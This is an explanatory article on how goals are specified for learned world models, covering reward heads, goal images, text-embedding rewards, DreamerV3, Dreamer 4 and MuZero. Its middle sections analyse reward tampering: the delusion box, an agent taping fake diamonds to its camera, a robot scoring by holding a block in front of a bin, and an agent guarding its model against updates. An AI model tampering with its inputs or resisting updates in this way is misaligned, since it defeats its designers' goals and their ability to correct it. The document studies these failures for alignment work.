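# Specifying objectives over learned latent representations in practice

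## What a learned world model is and what it means to give it a goal

A world model is a program that predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. The idea comes from control engineering. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, trace it to the 1960s and 1970s, when most engineers who controlled machines this way relied on hand-written equations or simulators. A learned world model replaces the hand-written part with a neural network trained on recordings, usually video paired with the actions that a robot or game character took at each moment. The network makes its predictions in an internal code, a list of numbers that it learned in training and no engineer designed. To act on the predictions, an agent also needs an objective, which scores predicted futures as better or worse. Writing an objective is awkward when each future is a list of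 unlabelled numbers.

### Encoder, latent state and predictor

Most learned world models have two main parts. The encoder is a network that turns an observation, such as a camera frame, into a latent state: a vector of learned numbers that stands for the situation. The predictor takes a latent state and an action and computes the latent state that should come next. With o for the observation, z for the latent state and a for the action at time t:

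zₜ = encoder(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = predictor(zₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks an imagined latent, one that the predictor computed rather than one that the encoder produced from a real frame. If you feed the imagined latent back into the predictor with another action, you get an imagined latent two steps ahead. Repeating this gives an imagined rollout, a predicted course of events that needs no new camera frames. Errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the errors in the previous one.

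*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a world model trained from raw pixels. Its encoder turns a frame of 224 by 224 pixels into a latent vector of 192 numbers. Training minimises two terms. The first is the squared difference between the predictor's latent for the next frame and the encoder's latent for that frame. Minimising this term alone can lead to collapse, where the encoder maps every frame to the same vector and the predictor is never wrong. The second term discourages collapse by penalising latents that are not spread out like a Gaussian. Neither term refers to blocks, grippers or tasks, and the training data contain no rewards.

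Other models learn their codes in other ways. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an encoder to compress each frame of a racing game into 32 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the frame. Some later models also learn to predict reward, which encourages the code to represent whatever the reward depends on. In every case the training signal determines what the latent contains, and anyone who later wants to state a goal has to work with that.

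### Two ways of using the predictions

The terms below come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, often with later rewards counting for less. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and the aim is to find one with a high expected return. Control engineers usually flip the sign and minimise a cost. If the task is to reach some place, the reward can be simple. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang et al., 2025) defines it as 1 when the agent's state equals the goal state and 0 otherwise.

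One way to use a world model is to search for good actions at the moment of acting. The component that does this is the planner, and a common choice is the cross-entropy method (CEM). With LeWorldModel's settings it runs like this:

1. Encode the current frame into a latent state.
2. Draw 300 random sequences of five actions from a Gaussian distribution.
3. Run each sequence through the predictor and let the objective score the imagined rollout.
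4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, and move the Gaussian so that its mean and spread match theirs.
5. Go back to step 2 and sample from the new Gaussian. After ten rounds (thirty on a harder block-pushing task), take the final mean as the plan.

Each of the five actions covers five steps of the environment, so the plan extends 25 steps ahead. CEM needs only scores, so the objective can be almost any function that returns a number. CEM isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and the search gets harder as the number of action dimensions grows. Each plan requires 3,000 scores, from ten rounds of 300 candidates, and a search that size will tend to turn up action sequences that score well by mistake, if there are any.

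In model predictive control, the agent executes the first part of its plan, encodes a new frame and plans again from there. Sobal and colleagues re-planned after every action in their system, PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model), using a relative of CEM that averages the candidate plans with weights based on their cost. LeWorldModel instead executes all 25 steps of its plan before it encodes a new frame. Re-planning limits the damage from prediction errors because each rollout starts from a real observation. It helps much less with a bad objective, because the same objective scores the new plan.

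The other way is to train a policy on imagined rollouts and then let it act without any search. Ha and Schmidhuber were early to do this. They split the agent into an encoder, a predictor with a memory, and a controller, which was the policy. For a racing game, they trained the encoder and predictor, which had about 4.8 million parameters between them, on 10,000 runs of random driving with no reward signal. Only the controller, a linear map with 867 parameters, was trained on the reward, and this was done in the actual game. It averaged 906 points over 100 trials, where the game counts 900 as solved. In their next experiment, a shooter in which the agent dodges fireballs and the score is the number of time steps it survives, they trained the controller entirely inside the model's rollouts and then transferred it to the game.

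A policy uses the objective during training, so choosing actions afterwards takes little computation, but a policy that has learned one task needs more training for another. A planner uses the objective at every decision, which takes more computation. Sobal and colleagues report that evaluating PLDM took about 100 times as long as evaluating methods with a trained policy. However, a planner's goal is easy to change. By reversing the sign of the cost, they made an agent that had been reaching target positions run away from a pursuer, without retraining the encoder or predictor.

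### Connecting a human goal to the latent state

The sign trick works because the cost is a separate component on top of the model. The *stable-worldmodel* software makes this separation explicit. Its planners require a world model to provide one function, `get_cost`, which maps candidate actions to numbers, and the designer must express the agent's entire objective in that function.

Suppose the designer wants a block to end up in a bin. In a hand-written simulator, this goal takes one line of code because the block and the bin each have a position variable. A learned model might instead represent the scene as about 192 numbers, none of them labelled "block". The block's position may be spread over many of these numbers and mixed with the position of the arm or the colour of the table. It may also be missing if the training signal didn't favour keeping it. The designer therefore needs a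 way to express the goal in terms of the model's representation.

In working systems, engineers give a world model a goal in three ways. They can train a reward head, a small network that predicts reward from a latent state, on examples where the reward is known. They can encode an image of the desired outcome into a goal latent and score imagined latents by their distance from it. Or they can use a separately trained embedding model, often one that handles both images and text, and set the reward to the similarity between its embeddings of the observation and of a description of the goal.

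Each of these returns a number for any state the planner tries. The number will usually look sensible on familiar cases, but it also has to reflect what the designer meant, including in states that nobody checked.

Giving a learned world model a goal is a practical form of an older problem in AI alignment called ontology identification. An agent's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world. Ontology identification is the problem of making a goal refer to the intended things when the agent's ontology is learned, is unfamiliar to the designer and may change.

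### TwoRoom, the standard small test

Several experiments on latent objectives use TwoRoom, a tiny environment that Sobal and colleagues introduced. It shows two rooms from above, separated by a wall with one doorway. The agent is a dot that starts in a random place and must go through the doorway to reach a random target in the other room. In the original version, the image is 64 by 64 pixels, the dot moves less than 2.45 pixels per step, and it has 200 steps to come within 1.4 pixels of the target. The wall and the doorway never move.

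The LeWorldModel team made a larger version with a red dot and recorded 10,000 episodes in which a scripted, slightly noisy policy heads for the doorway and then for the target. Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher who rebuilt LeWorldModel from the published material, tested how exactly this environment can be reproduced (*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, 2026). When he put the dot back at recorded positions and redrew the image, it matched the recorded frame with zero pixel error. When he replayed recorded actions, the dot was still exactly on its recorded path forty steps later. The dot's two coordinates therefore determine the whole image, and together with the actions they determine what happens next.

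Researchers like TwoRoom because they know where the dot is in every frame, so they can compare the model's distance between any two frames with the true distance. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) did this for 7,140 pairs of positions without running a planner. Nobody has a comparable ground truth for how far a kitchen is from being tidy. TwoRoom can also separate an objective that measures closeness from one that measures reachability, the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another, because two points on either side of the wall can be a few pixels apart but many steps from each other.

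Two numbers would completely describe the TwoRoom world, but a model can learn a much more complicated code for it. Singh trained two models with the same encoder design on the same recordings, changing only how he prepared the actions and pixels. He then fitted a linear probe to each, a simple model that predicts the dot's position from the latent state. Both probes explained more than 99.7% of the variation in position, but one model's latents spread over roughly 19 effective dimensions out of 192, and the other's over roughly 68. Both sets of latents contain the position along with a good deal else that Singh did not identify, and there is no reason to expect an objective fitted to one model's latents to be meaningful when applied to the other's.

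Success in TwoRoom is weak evidence that a method will work on robots. Sobal and colleagues caution that their own results all come from simple navigation and may not carry over to physical machines. The dot in TwoRoom has nothing to push, grasp or drop, nothing blocks the view, and the colours never change. The ranking of methods can also change from one toy problem to another. LeWorldModel beat PLDM at Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, but lost to it in TwoRoom. Maes and colleagues suspect that LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty is poorly suited to such a simple environment.

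A TwoRoom success rate is close to meaningless without its goal distance and step limit. When Singh ran LeWorldModel's released weights with goals 25 frames ahead in a recorded episode and a limit of 50 steps, the agent reached 42 of 50 goals, while random actions reached 9. With goals 100 frames ahead and a limit of 150 steps, the same weights reached 7 of 50.

A further weakness is sensitivity to visual changes, which TwoRoom cannot reveal with its usual fixed colours. The stable-worldmodel team tested LeWorldModel on Push-T while altering one visual feature at a time. It reached 50.8% of goals with nothing altered and 6% after the background colour changed, although the block, target and physics stayed the same.

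## Choosing what the objective reads: raw observations, latent states or an outside judge

An objective can't read the actual state of the world, such as where a block is or whether it is in the bin, because a robot has only camera frames and what its model can infer from them. The designer therefore has to choose a substitute input. The objective can read the raw observation, such as the pixels where the bin appears, or it can read the latent state. It can also pass the observation to a separate model, such as one trained on captioned images, and use that model's judgement as the score.

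Objectives based on raw observations, latent states or an outside judge may rank outcomes the same way on familiar scenes. Their rankings differ when the agent can change what its camera shows without changing what the designer cares about. Most of the theory on this is older than current world models, and it supports using the latent state.

### Rewarding the observation: the delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked what an ideal learner would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. They placed a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent picks an action and a program for the box to run. The program turns the world's output into the observation the agent receives. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

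Take an agent whose reward arrives as part of its observation, with a maximum of 1 per step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects from ordinary work. If it uses the box to show itself a reward of 1 forever, it expects at least P. If it doesn't, it expects at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect score in any world without a box. The box wins once

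P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If ordinary work earns 0.5 on average, the agent switches to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One earns utility when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and it prefers the box whenever faking those observations takes fewer steps than reaching the goal. An agent that compares its camera frame with a picture of the desired outcome is of this type, since it could succeed by holding the picture up to the lens. The other earns utility by predicting its next input, so it programs the box to emit something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing from a sequence it wrote itself. No real computer could run these idealised agents, and Ring and Orseau give arguments rather than full proofs.

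*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The agent sees only four tiles at a time and earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent earns the most by covering all four visible tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

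They also point out that the agent's incentive to fake observations depends on whether it needs them itself. If it plans from the same observations that the reward function reads, it loses useful information by faking them. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fool that camera and still see clearly. The same is true of an outside judge that scores images. If those images come from a separate camera, the agent loses little by spoiling them, so being outside doesn't by itself make the judge safer.

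### Rewarding the inferred state

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed that an agent first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility as a function of the model's internal state. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness from that belief. What he sees in a film on television doesn't change it.

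He used two toy agents to show that this removes the incentive to use the box. In the first example, three hidden true-or-false variables follow a fixed rule, except that one of them takes the opposite value 1% of the time. The agent sees two of the variables and gets utility for matching the third, which it has to infer. It can overwrite both of its observations, but it would then miss the random changes, estimate the third variable less accurately and get less expected utility, so it leaves them alone. In the second example, the agent has to match the next value of a variable that can change only once every four steps. It averages 0.875 utility per step if it watches the variable and 0.5 if it overwrites its view.

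Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove a general rule. The argument also depends on some randomness in the world, because in a deterministic environment an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. TwoRoom, which is deterministic, is close to that case.

Everitt and colleagues developed the same idea under the name of belief-based rewards. A belief state summarizes the relevant parts of everything the agent has seen and done, and can be a probability distribution over possible situations or the memory of a recurrent neural network. The reward function takes this summary as input, and observations matter only because they keep the summary accurate. In the grid, an agent that remembers taping a fake diamond to its lens can believe that there is no diamond there, and it then receives no reward for the fake. The agent has a reason to learn such beliefs because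 adding a fifth fake clears the view, so a model that keeps track of the real diamonds will predict later observations better.

### What the remedy assumes

Belief-based rewards work only if the reward function can determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task, as Everitt and colleagues state. If the function wrongly rewards some belief states, the agent can score well by reaching them, without any tampering.

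In the classical theory of planning with hidden states, the condition is easy to meet because the designer lists the possible states in advance. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) defines the reward for a belief b and action a as the average over the states that the agent considers possible:

r(b, a) = E[r(s, a)], with s drawn from b

If the block being in the bin is worth 1 and anything else 0, an agent that is 90% sure the block is in the bin has an expected reward of 0.9. This calculation works because each entry of the belief vector b is the probability of a known state, whereas the entries of a learned latent have no such predefined meaning. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes a world model's internal state as a learned statistic of the agent's history and does not assume that it equals the physical state.

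Everitt and colleagues illustrate the risk of reading latent states with two models that are each 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model represents this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if it read the second. Further training could switch a model from one encoding to the other even if the world stayed the same. An agent that foresees the switch may have an incentive to protect its old model from updates. Everitt and colleagues avoid this incentive with an agent that plans as if it will always use its current model.

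The latent state may also lack information the goal depends on. If the block drops into an opaque bin and no later camera frame could reveal it, training a model to predict frames does not push it to encode where the block went.

Many current world models have a more basic problem. LeWorldModel's encoder computes a latent state from a single frame, so a good enough photograph of a full bin, held in front of the lens, produces nearly the same latent as a full bin. An objective on that latent is effectively an objective on the observation, and the delusion-box argument applies to it. To believe that the photograph is a photograph, the agent needs a state that carries over from earlier steps. In *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, Murphy (2026) has the agent compute its new state from the old state, the last action and the new observation.

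The agent can't check directly whether the world satisfies the goal, so Murphy then replaces that check with a learned model that returns a number between 0 and 1. Training this model directly requires an independent source of answers, such as labels from the environment, because it would learn nothing from its own output.

Hibbard saw the same gap. His utility functions begin as specifications, perhaps a text description or a set of images, which the agent must match to structures in its learned model. For example, if utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent has to find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and something that corresponds to his health. Hibbard doesn't explain how this matching works and assumes that an algorithm for it exists. He allows that the match may fail, and that it may change as the agent keeps learning. His later note, *Wireheading, the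 Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), adds that the model must also be accurate, because mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer is a worse problem than self-delusion.

If the agent's latent states don't match the world, it is only maximising a function of its own internals. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a class of agents that value their internal states, including an imaginary "happiness bot".

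### The three practical routes compared

The reward head, the goal latent and the embedding-similarity reward are three attempts at the matching step that Hibbard left out, and each requires something different from the designer.

| | Reward head | Goal latent | Embedding-similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | The latent state | The latent state | The observation, through a separate model |
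| Designer supplies | Reward labels on recorded experience | A picture of the outcome | A sentence (or an image or video) and a pretrained judge |
| Can change without retraining | Little: a new task usually needs new labels and a refitted head, though the world model can stay | The goal, by swapping the picture | The goal, by rewriting the sentence |
| End state | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is visible and easy to name |
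| Maintained condition | Yes, if the labels reward every step on which it holds | Only if the cost scores every step and not just the last | Only if the judge scores every step |
| Prohibition | Yes, if the data contain labelled violations | Poorly: reversing the cost repels the agent from one pictured state | Easy to write, but the score may barely respond to "don't" |
| Typical failure | High predicted reward in states unlike the labelled ones | Preference for look-alike states that are many steps away | High scores for images that fit the words without the outcome |

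TwoRoom and Push-T both require reaching an end state, so success there is little evidence of how well an objective handles maintained conditions or prohibitions. The rows for those two cases follow from how each objective computes its score.

In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) describe a drawback of being able to swap goal images freely, which is that success depends entirely on whether distance between latents reflects progress. In their navigation tests, this distance sometimes favoured a similar-looking spot on the wrong side of a wall.

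Language is the most popular way to state a goal for models that score a robot's progress on a task, according to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026). It is easy to encode, works with existing vision-language models and often suffices for simple tasks. Goal images capture physical details that are hard to put into words. Goals written as programs allow precise rewards but suit simulators and instrumented workspaces, where the program can use more than raw images.

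### "Put the red block in the bin"

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with several blocks and a bin, and someone wants the red block in the bin.

To train a reward head, an engineer records attempts and labels each step 1 if the red block is in the bin and 0 otherwise. The labels could come from a person watching the video or from a weight sensor under the bin. The head learns whatever separates the ones from the zeros, so if the arm always hovers over the bin after a success, the head may learn to reward hovering. If no other block ever went into the bin during recording, the labels don't show whether colour matters. They also don't show whether a block still in the gripper counts, unless the recordings include that case.

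More labels would fix many of these errors, but one ambiguity would remain however many were added. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay on how to point an AI system at a goal, illustrates it with bridge-building. A classifier that reads camera images will accept a video of a bridge, while one that reads the learned model's state might correctly reject it because nobody built a bridge. But the hypothesis "the situations that people labelled as bridges in this training set" fits the labels at least as well as the intended concept does. Negative examples can't rule it out, since the labels are correct by its definition. The essay suggests asking people about imagined cases in which nobody is labelling anything, which would require explaining the model's states in terms that people understand.

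To make a goal latent, the engineer puts the block in the bin by hand, takes a photograph and encodes it. This requires no labels, but the photograph also fixes the position of the arm, the other blocks and the shadows, with no indication of which parts matter. Mylonas and Spyropoulos's system divides an image into 256 patches, represents each with 1,280 numbers and averages the squared differences from the goal over all of them equally. Suppose that a misplaced block changes four patches and a misplaced arm changes forty. If the differences per patch are about the same size, the arm contributes ten times as much to the objective as the block. The plan that scores best may then copy the arm's pose and leave the block on the table.

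The photograph also doesn't show how to reach the goal, so in practice someone has to specify the steps as well as the outcome. *Grounded World Model* (2026) notes that V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model that plans towards goal images, needs two intermediate images besides the final one for a single pick-and-place task, and switches between them on a fixed schedule.

With an embedding-similarity reward, the engineer types the sentence, and a pretrained model scores how well each camera image fits it. The sentence identifies the block and its colour as what matters, which the photograph couldn't do. It leaves unspecified which bin to use, if there are two, and whether the block may hang over the rim. How the model scores these details depends on its training, which the engineer didn't control. From a single camera, a block held in front of the bin can look much like a block inside it, so the arm might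 earn a high score by holding it there. This is a mild version of the delusion box, and it requires only a planner that searches for high scores, not an intention to deceive.

A judge that compares images with text also can't directly score the imagined latents that a planner produces. *Grounded World Model* avoids this problem by building the world model inside an embedding space that training has already aligned with language. LAGO, the system in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026), instead learns to turn an instruction into target states in the world model's own latent space, given the current scene. The paper reports that this works better than dedicated vision-language reward models, even when those models plan with the true dynamics. The objective then reads the latent state again, and the designer only has to write a sentence. But the sentence is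 as ambiguous as before, and the designer can't simply look up in the target whether the block is in the bin or hanging above it.

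## Training a reward head together with the world model

If every recorded step comes with a reward, a designer can train a reward head to predict those rewards and let the agent pursue the predictions. The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer series, developed largely at Google DeepMind. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which used a single set of settings to learn more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. DreamerV3 has a world model, a policy (the actor) and a critic, a network that estimates the value of a state. All three train at the same time on recorded experience, which the agent keeps adding to as it acts.

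### The joint loss

DreamerV3's latent state consists of a memory h, which a recurrent network updates at every step, and a set of discrete codes z. The encoder computes probabilities from h and the current observation, then samples z from those probabilities. In the formulas below, "~" means "drawn from".

Memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Encoder: zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, oₜ)

Predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)

Reward head: r̂ₜ ~ p(r | hₜ, zₜ)

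The predictor has to guess the codes without the observation. Two more networks take the same latent state as input. A decoder reconstructs the observation, and a continue head predicts whether the episode goes on (c = 1) or ends (c = 0). Training minimises one combined loss at each step:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_pred is small when the model gives a high probability to the observation, reward and continue flag that actually occurred. L_dyn and L_rep both measure the gap between the encoder's probabilities and the predictor's. L_dyn moves the predictor towards the encoder, while L_rep, with a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. Both terms stop affecting training once the gap falls below a threshold, because otherwise the model could make its codes easy to predict by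 dropping information about the observation.

Gradients from every term in L_pred flow back through the same encoder and memory, so an error in predicted reward changes both the reward head and the code it takes as input.

The reward head can predict reward accurately only if the latent state contains the information the reward depends on. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 earns 1 point the first time in an episode that it obtains each of twelve items on the way to a diamond. The first log it collects earns a point and later logs earn nothing, although the screen may look much the same. Hafner and colleagues therefore added the highest count of each item so far in the episode to the observation.

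### Predicting a reward as weights on buckets

Rewards vary enormously in size. In DreamerV3's Minecraft set-up, losing a heart of health costs 0.01, while scores in some Atari games run to hundreds of thousands. If the head output a single number and training minimised the squared error, a large reward would produce a large correction and could destabilise the whole model. DreamerV3 instead has the head spread probability over a row of fixed reward values, called buckets. Their positions come from the function

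symexp(x) = sign(x) · (e^|x| − 1)

with x running from −20 to 20. The buckets sit close together near zero and far apart at the extremes, and the outermost lie at about plus and minus 485 million. The predicted reward is the average of the bucket positions, weighted by their probabilities.

Training also needs to express the true reward in this form. The rule, known as twohot encoding, puts all the weight on the two nearest buckets, with more on the closer one. Take toy buckets at whole-number values of x. A reward of 10 falls between symexp(2) = 6.39 and symexp(3) = 19.09, so its weights are

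on 6.39: (19.09 − 10) / (19.09 − 6.39) = 0.716

on 19.09: (10 − 6.39) / (19.09 − 6.39) = 0.284

The weighted average 0.716 × 6.39 + 0.284 × 19.09 gives back 10. The head then trains as a classifier, with a cross-entropy loss between its probabilities and these two weights. The correction to each output is the difference between its predicted probability and its target weight, so it can't exceed 1 in size, however large the reward is.

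Buckets also handle uncertain rewards better than a head that predicts log(1 + reward) with a squared error. Suppose a state gives a reward of 0 half the time and 100 the other half. The squared-error head would learn to predict the average of the logarithms, which converts back to a reward of about 9. The bucketed head can give half its probability to each outcome and predict the true average of 50.

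Hafner and colleagues also set the head's output weights to zero before training. All buckets then have equal probability, so the positive and negative ones cancel and the first predictions are zero. With random starting weights, the head sometimes predicted large rewards at first, which delayed learning.

### Returns made of predictions

The actor learns entirely from imagined rollouts. Training takes a latent state from a recorded sequence and lets the world model run forward for 15 steps, with the actor choosing the actions. The reward head scores each imagined latent and the critic estimates its value. From these numbers Dreamer computes a λ-return for each step. In the notation of Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, a later variant of DreamerV3, the formula is

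Rₜ = r̂ₜ₊₁ + γ ĉₜ₊₁ · [(1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λ Rₜ₊₁]

and at the last imagined step R is simply the critic's value. Here γ = 0.997 is the discount on later rewards, ĉ is the predicted continue flag and v is the critic's estimate. The number λ, set to 0.95, controls how far to rely on the rollout. At λ = 0 each return would consist of one predicted reward plus the critic's opinion of the next state. At λ = 1 it would add up all the predicted rewards and use the critic only at the end.

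For example, suppose a two-step rollout has predicted rewards of 0 and 1, the critic values the middle and final states at 4 and 5, and the episode continues throughout. Working backwards, the return from the middle state is 1 + 0.997 × 5 = 5.985. The return from the start is 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 5.985), or about 5.87. If the critic valued the starting state at 3, the return is higher than the critic's estimate, so training makes the actor's first action more likely in that state.

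The actor learns only from predicted rewards. Real rewards train the reward head, and they also train the critic a little, through an additional loss on recorded sequences with a weight of 0.3. If the reward head misses a reward or predicts one falsely, that error becomes part of the actor's objective.

The critic accounts for more of the actor's objective than the formula makes obvious. With γ = 0.997, a reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted return of about 333, of which the fifteen imagined steps contribute at most 15. For a goal like this, the actor is mostly maximising the output of the critic, which was itself trained largely on the reward head's predictions.

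The method still works well where the environment gives a reliable reward. In Minecraft, every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples, while the three algorithms they compared it with found none. But by the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

### Dreamer 4: adding the goal after the model

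DreamerV3 needs rewards from the first day of training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, present Dreamer 4, which learns to predict video first and acquires a goal later. It is built on a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of vectors called tokens and lets each token draw information from others through a mechanism called attention. Training has three phases:

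1. A tokenizer learns to compress video frames into latent tokens, and the transformer learns to predict the next frame's tokens from earlier frames and actions. This phase uses no rewards.
2. The designers insert an extra "agent token" at each time step, which takes in a code for the current task. A policy head and a reward head are attached to its output. The policy head learns to copy the recorded player's actions, the reward head learns the recorded rewards, and the transformer continues to train on video prediction.
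3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts, with the same λ-return. Only the policy head and a new value head change. The transformer and the reward head stay frozen, which also prevents the code from shifting underneath the reward head.

Unfreezing the transformer in the last phase gave small further gains, but it took more compute and needed extra losses to preserve the transformer's other functions.

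The agent tokens can attend to every other token, but no other token can attend to them. Hafner and colleagues call this crucial for avoiding causal confusion. Recordings labelled "mine a diamond" contain more diamonds than other recordings, so if the image tokens had access to the task, the model could learn that setting the task makes diamonds appear. A policy trained in that model would collect imagined diamonds without doing much to get them. With one-way attention, the policy can influence the predicted future only through its actions.

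The training data can introduce the same bias toward predicting success. Successes are otherwise rare, so in the later phases half of each training batch consists of sequences in which the player completes one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues apply the video prediction loss only to the other half, an ordinary sample, so that the model doesn't learn to overpredict success.

The reward head also predicts further ahead than DreamerV3's. It uses one agent-token output to predict the reward at the current step and at each of the next eight, with a separate output layer for each step. The policy head does the same for actions. Later rewards depend on actions the player has not yet taken, so the predictions for those rewards can only reflect what usually followed in the recordings.

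Hafner and colleagues tested whether Dreamer 4 could obtain a diamond in Minecraft without any practice in the game. They trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid contractors playing, which included video, mouse and keyboard actions, and a record of game events. They used the event record to define 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a stone pickaxe, each with a reward of 1 when the event happened and 0 otherwise. During evaluation, the agent received only the screen image and a written sequence of 25 instructions, beginning with 10 wood logs and ending with diamonds. Each of the 1,000 test episodes lasted an hour and began in a new random world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

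| Item | Copying players, from scratch | Copying players, starting from Gemma 3 | Copying players, starting from the world model | Dreamer 4, after training in imagination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

Gemma 3 is a pretrained vision-language model from Google. The last two columns differ only in the third phase, so comparing them shows the effect of optimizing the policy for the learned reward. The policy improved very little on easy items and a good deal on hard ones, and its average time to reach the iron pickaxe fell from 17 minutes to 13.3. Only the agent trained in imagination found any diamonds, in seven episodes (0.7%).

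The hand-written instructions mattered too. When Hafner and colleagues removed the task input from the agent in the third column, its success with the iron pickaxe fell from 16.9% to 0.1%. People had therefore supplied much of the goal by choosing events that the game could log and ordering them into a plan. Hafner and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of intermediate goals to future work.

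### What shapes the latent

Dreamer 4 can add a reward head late because video prediction has already produced a useful latent code. DreamerV3 offered earlier evidence that this could work. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested two versions of it on 14 tasks. In one, the reward and value heads still trained, but their errors could not change the encoder or memory. In the other, the decoder's errors were blocked instead. Performance depended mostly on the decoder's signal, so a reward head can do well on a code it had little part in shaping.

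Other agents use no decoder. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which encodes a game position into a latent state and searches over possible moves in latent space. Training unrolls the model for several steps along a recorded game and penalises errors in its predictions of the reward, the value and the policy at each step. The policy is trained to predict the moves that the search preferred. The latent state need not match the true state of the game or retain enough detail to redraw the board.

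The theory behind this is value equivalence. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies if it predicts the same returns for those policies as they would get in the real environment. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses MuZero's loss in these terms. The definition is tied to one reward function, so a value-equivalent model of "put the red block in the bin" could omit the blue block if that block never got in the way. An engineer who later wanted the blue block moved could collect new labels and fit a new reward head, but the latent state would contain no information about it.

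*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a planner for robot control that also has no decoder. It searches over short action sequences and scores them by predicted rewards plus an estimated value at the end. Besides the reward and value losses, it has a consistency loss that compares predicted latents with encoded ones, as LeWorldModel's first loss term does. The consistency loss alone would allow the latents to collapse, so the reward and value predictions have to supply most of the pressure to keep information. TD-MPC2 did well on 104 tasks with one set of settings, and Hansen and colleagues also trained a single agent with 317 million parameters on 80 of them. A model trained on many rewards presumably has to retain more than a model trained on one, although a new task could still depend on something that none of the 80 needed.

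Discarding information can also help. MuDreamer modifies DreamerV3 so that the decoder no longer shapes the latent, which instead learns from predicting rewards, values, continue flags and the action just taken. On 20 simulated control tasks with camera input, it averaged 784.7 points against DreamerV3's 739.6. When Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds with unrelated videos of driving cars, MuDreamer fell to 517.0, while their own reimplementation of DreamerV3 fell to 83.6, not far above the 47.9 of random actions. DreamerV3's reconstructions showed the scenery in detail but left out the robot's body. The reward loss also trained its latent, but the reward is only one number per step, while an image contains thousands.

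The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can produce poor images and still support good decisions, while an accurate image may omit what the reward depends on.

Reward alone is a weak training signal, however. When Burchi and Timofte removed both the value and action predictions, leaving only rewards and continue flags, MuDreamer's average score dropped from 784.7 to 505.4. On a sparse-reward task in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright, even the full MuDreamer scored only 582.0, against DreamerV3's 792.9. MuDreamer also needed a particular normalisation layer, without which the encoder's output collapsed on some tasks.

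Neither way of shaping the latent has displaced the other. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report that DreamerV3 beats MuZero on Atari overall with a fraction of the compute, but MuZero scores higher on many single games, such as Breakout (799 to 384). The Dreamer 4 paper still counts agents of this kind, including Dreamer 3, MuZero and TD-MPC2, among the strongest in reinforcement learning. It also argues that the older Dreamer designs could not fit complex real-world data, and gives this as the reason for moving to a large model pretrained on video.

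### What MuZero's model learns

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder that reconstructs images from its latent states, and compared the decoded images with the real ones. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded stones were accurate for the first few predicted moves but blurred by the twentieth. In Atari games, small moving objects were decoded least accurately, and in Breakout the decoder could not recover the ball even from the encoder's latent state, before any prediction. MuZero still played about as well with the decoder as without it.

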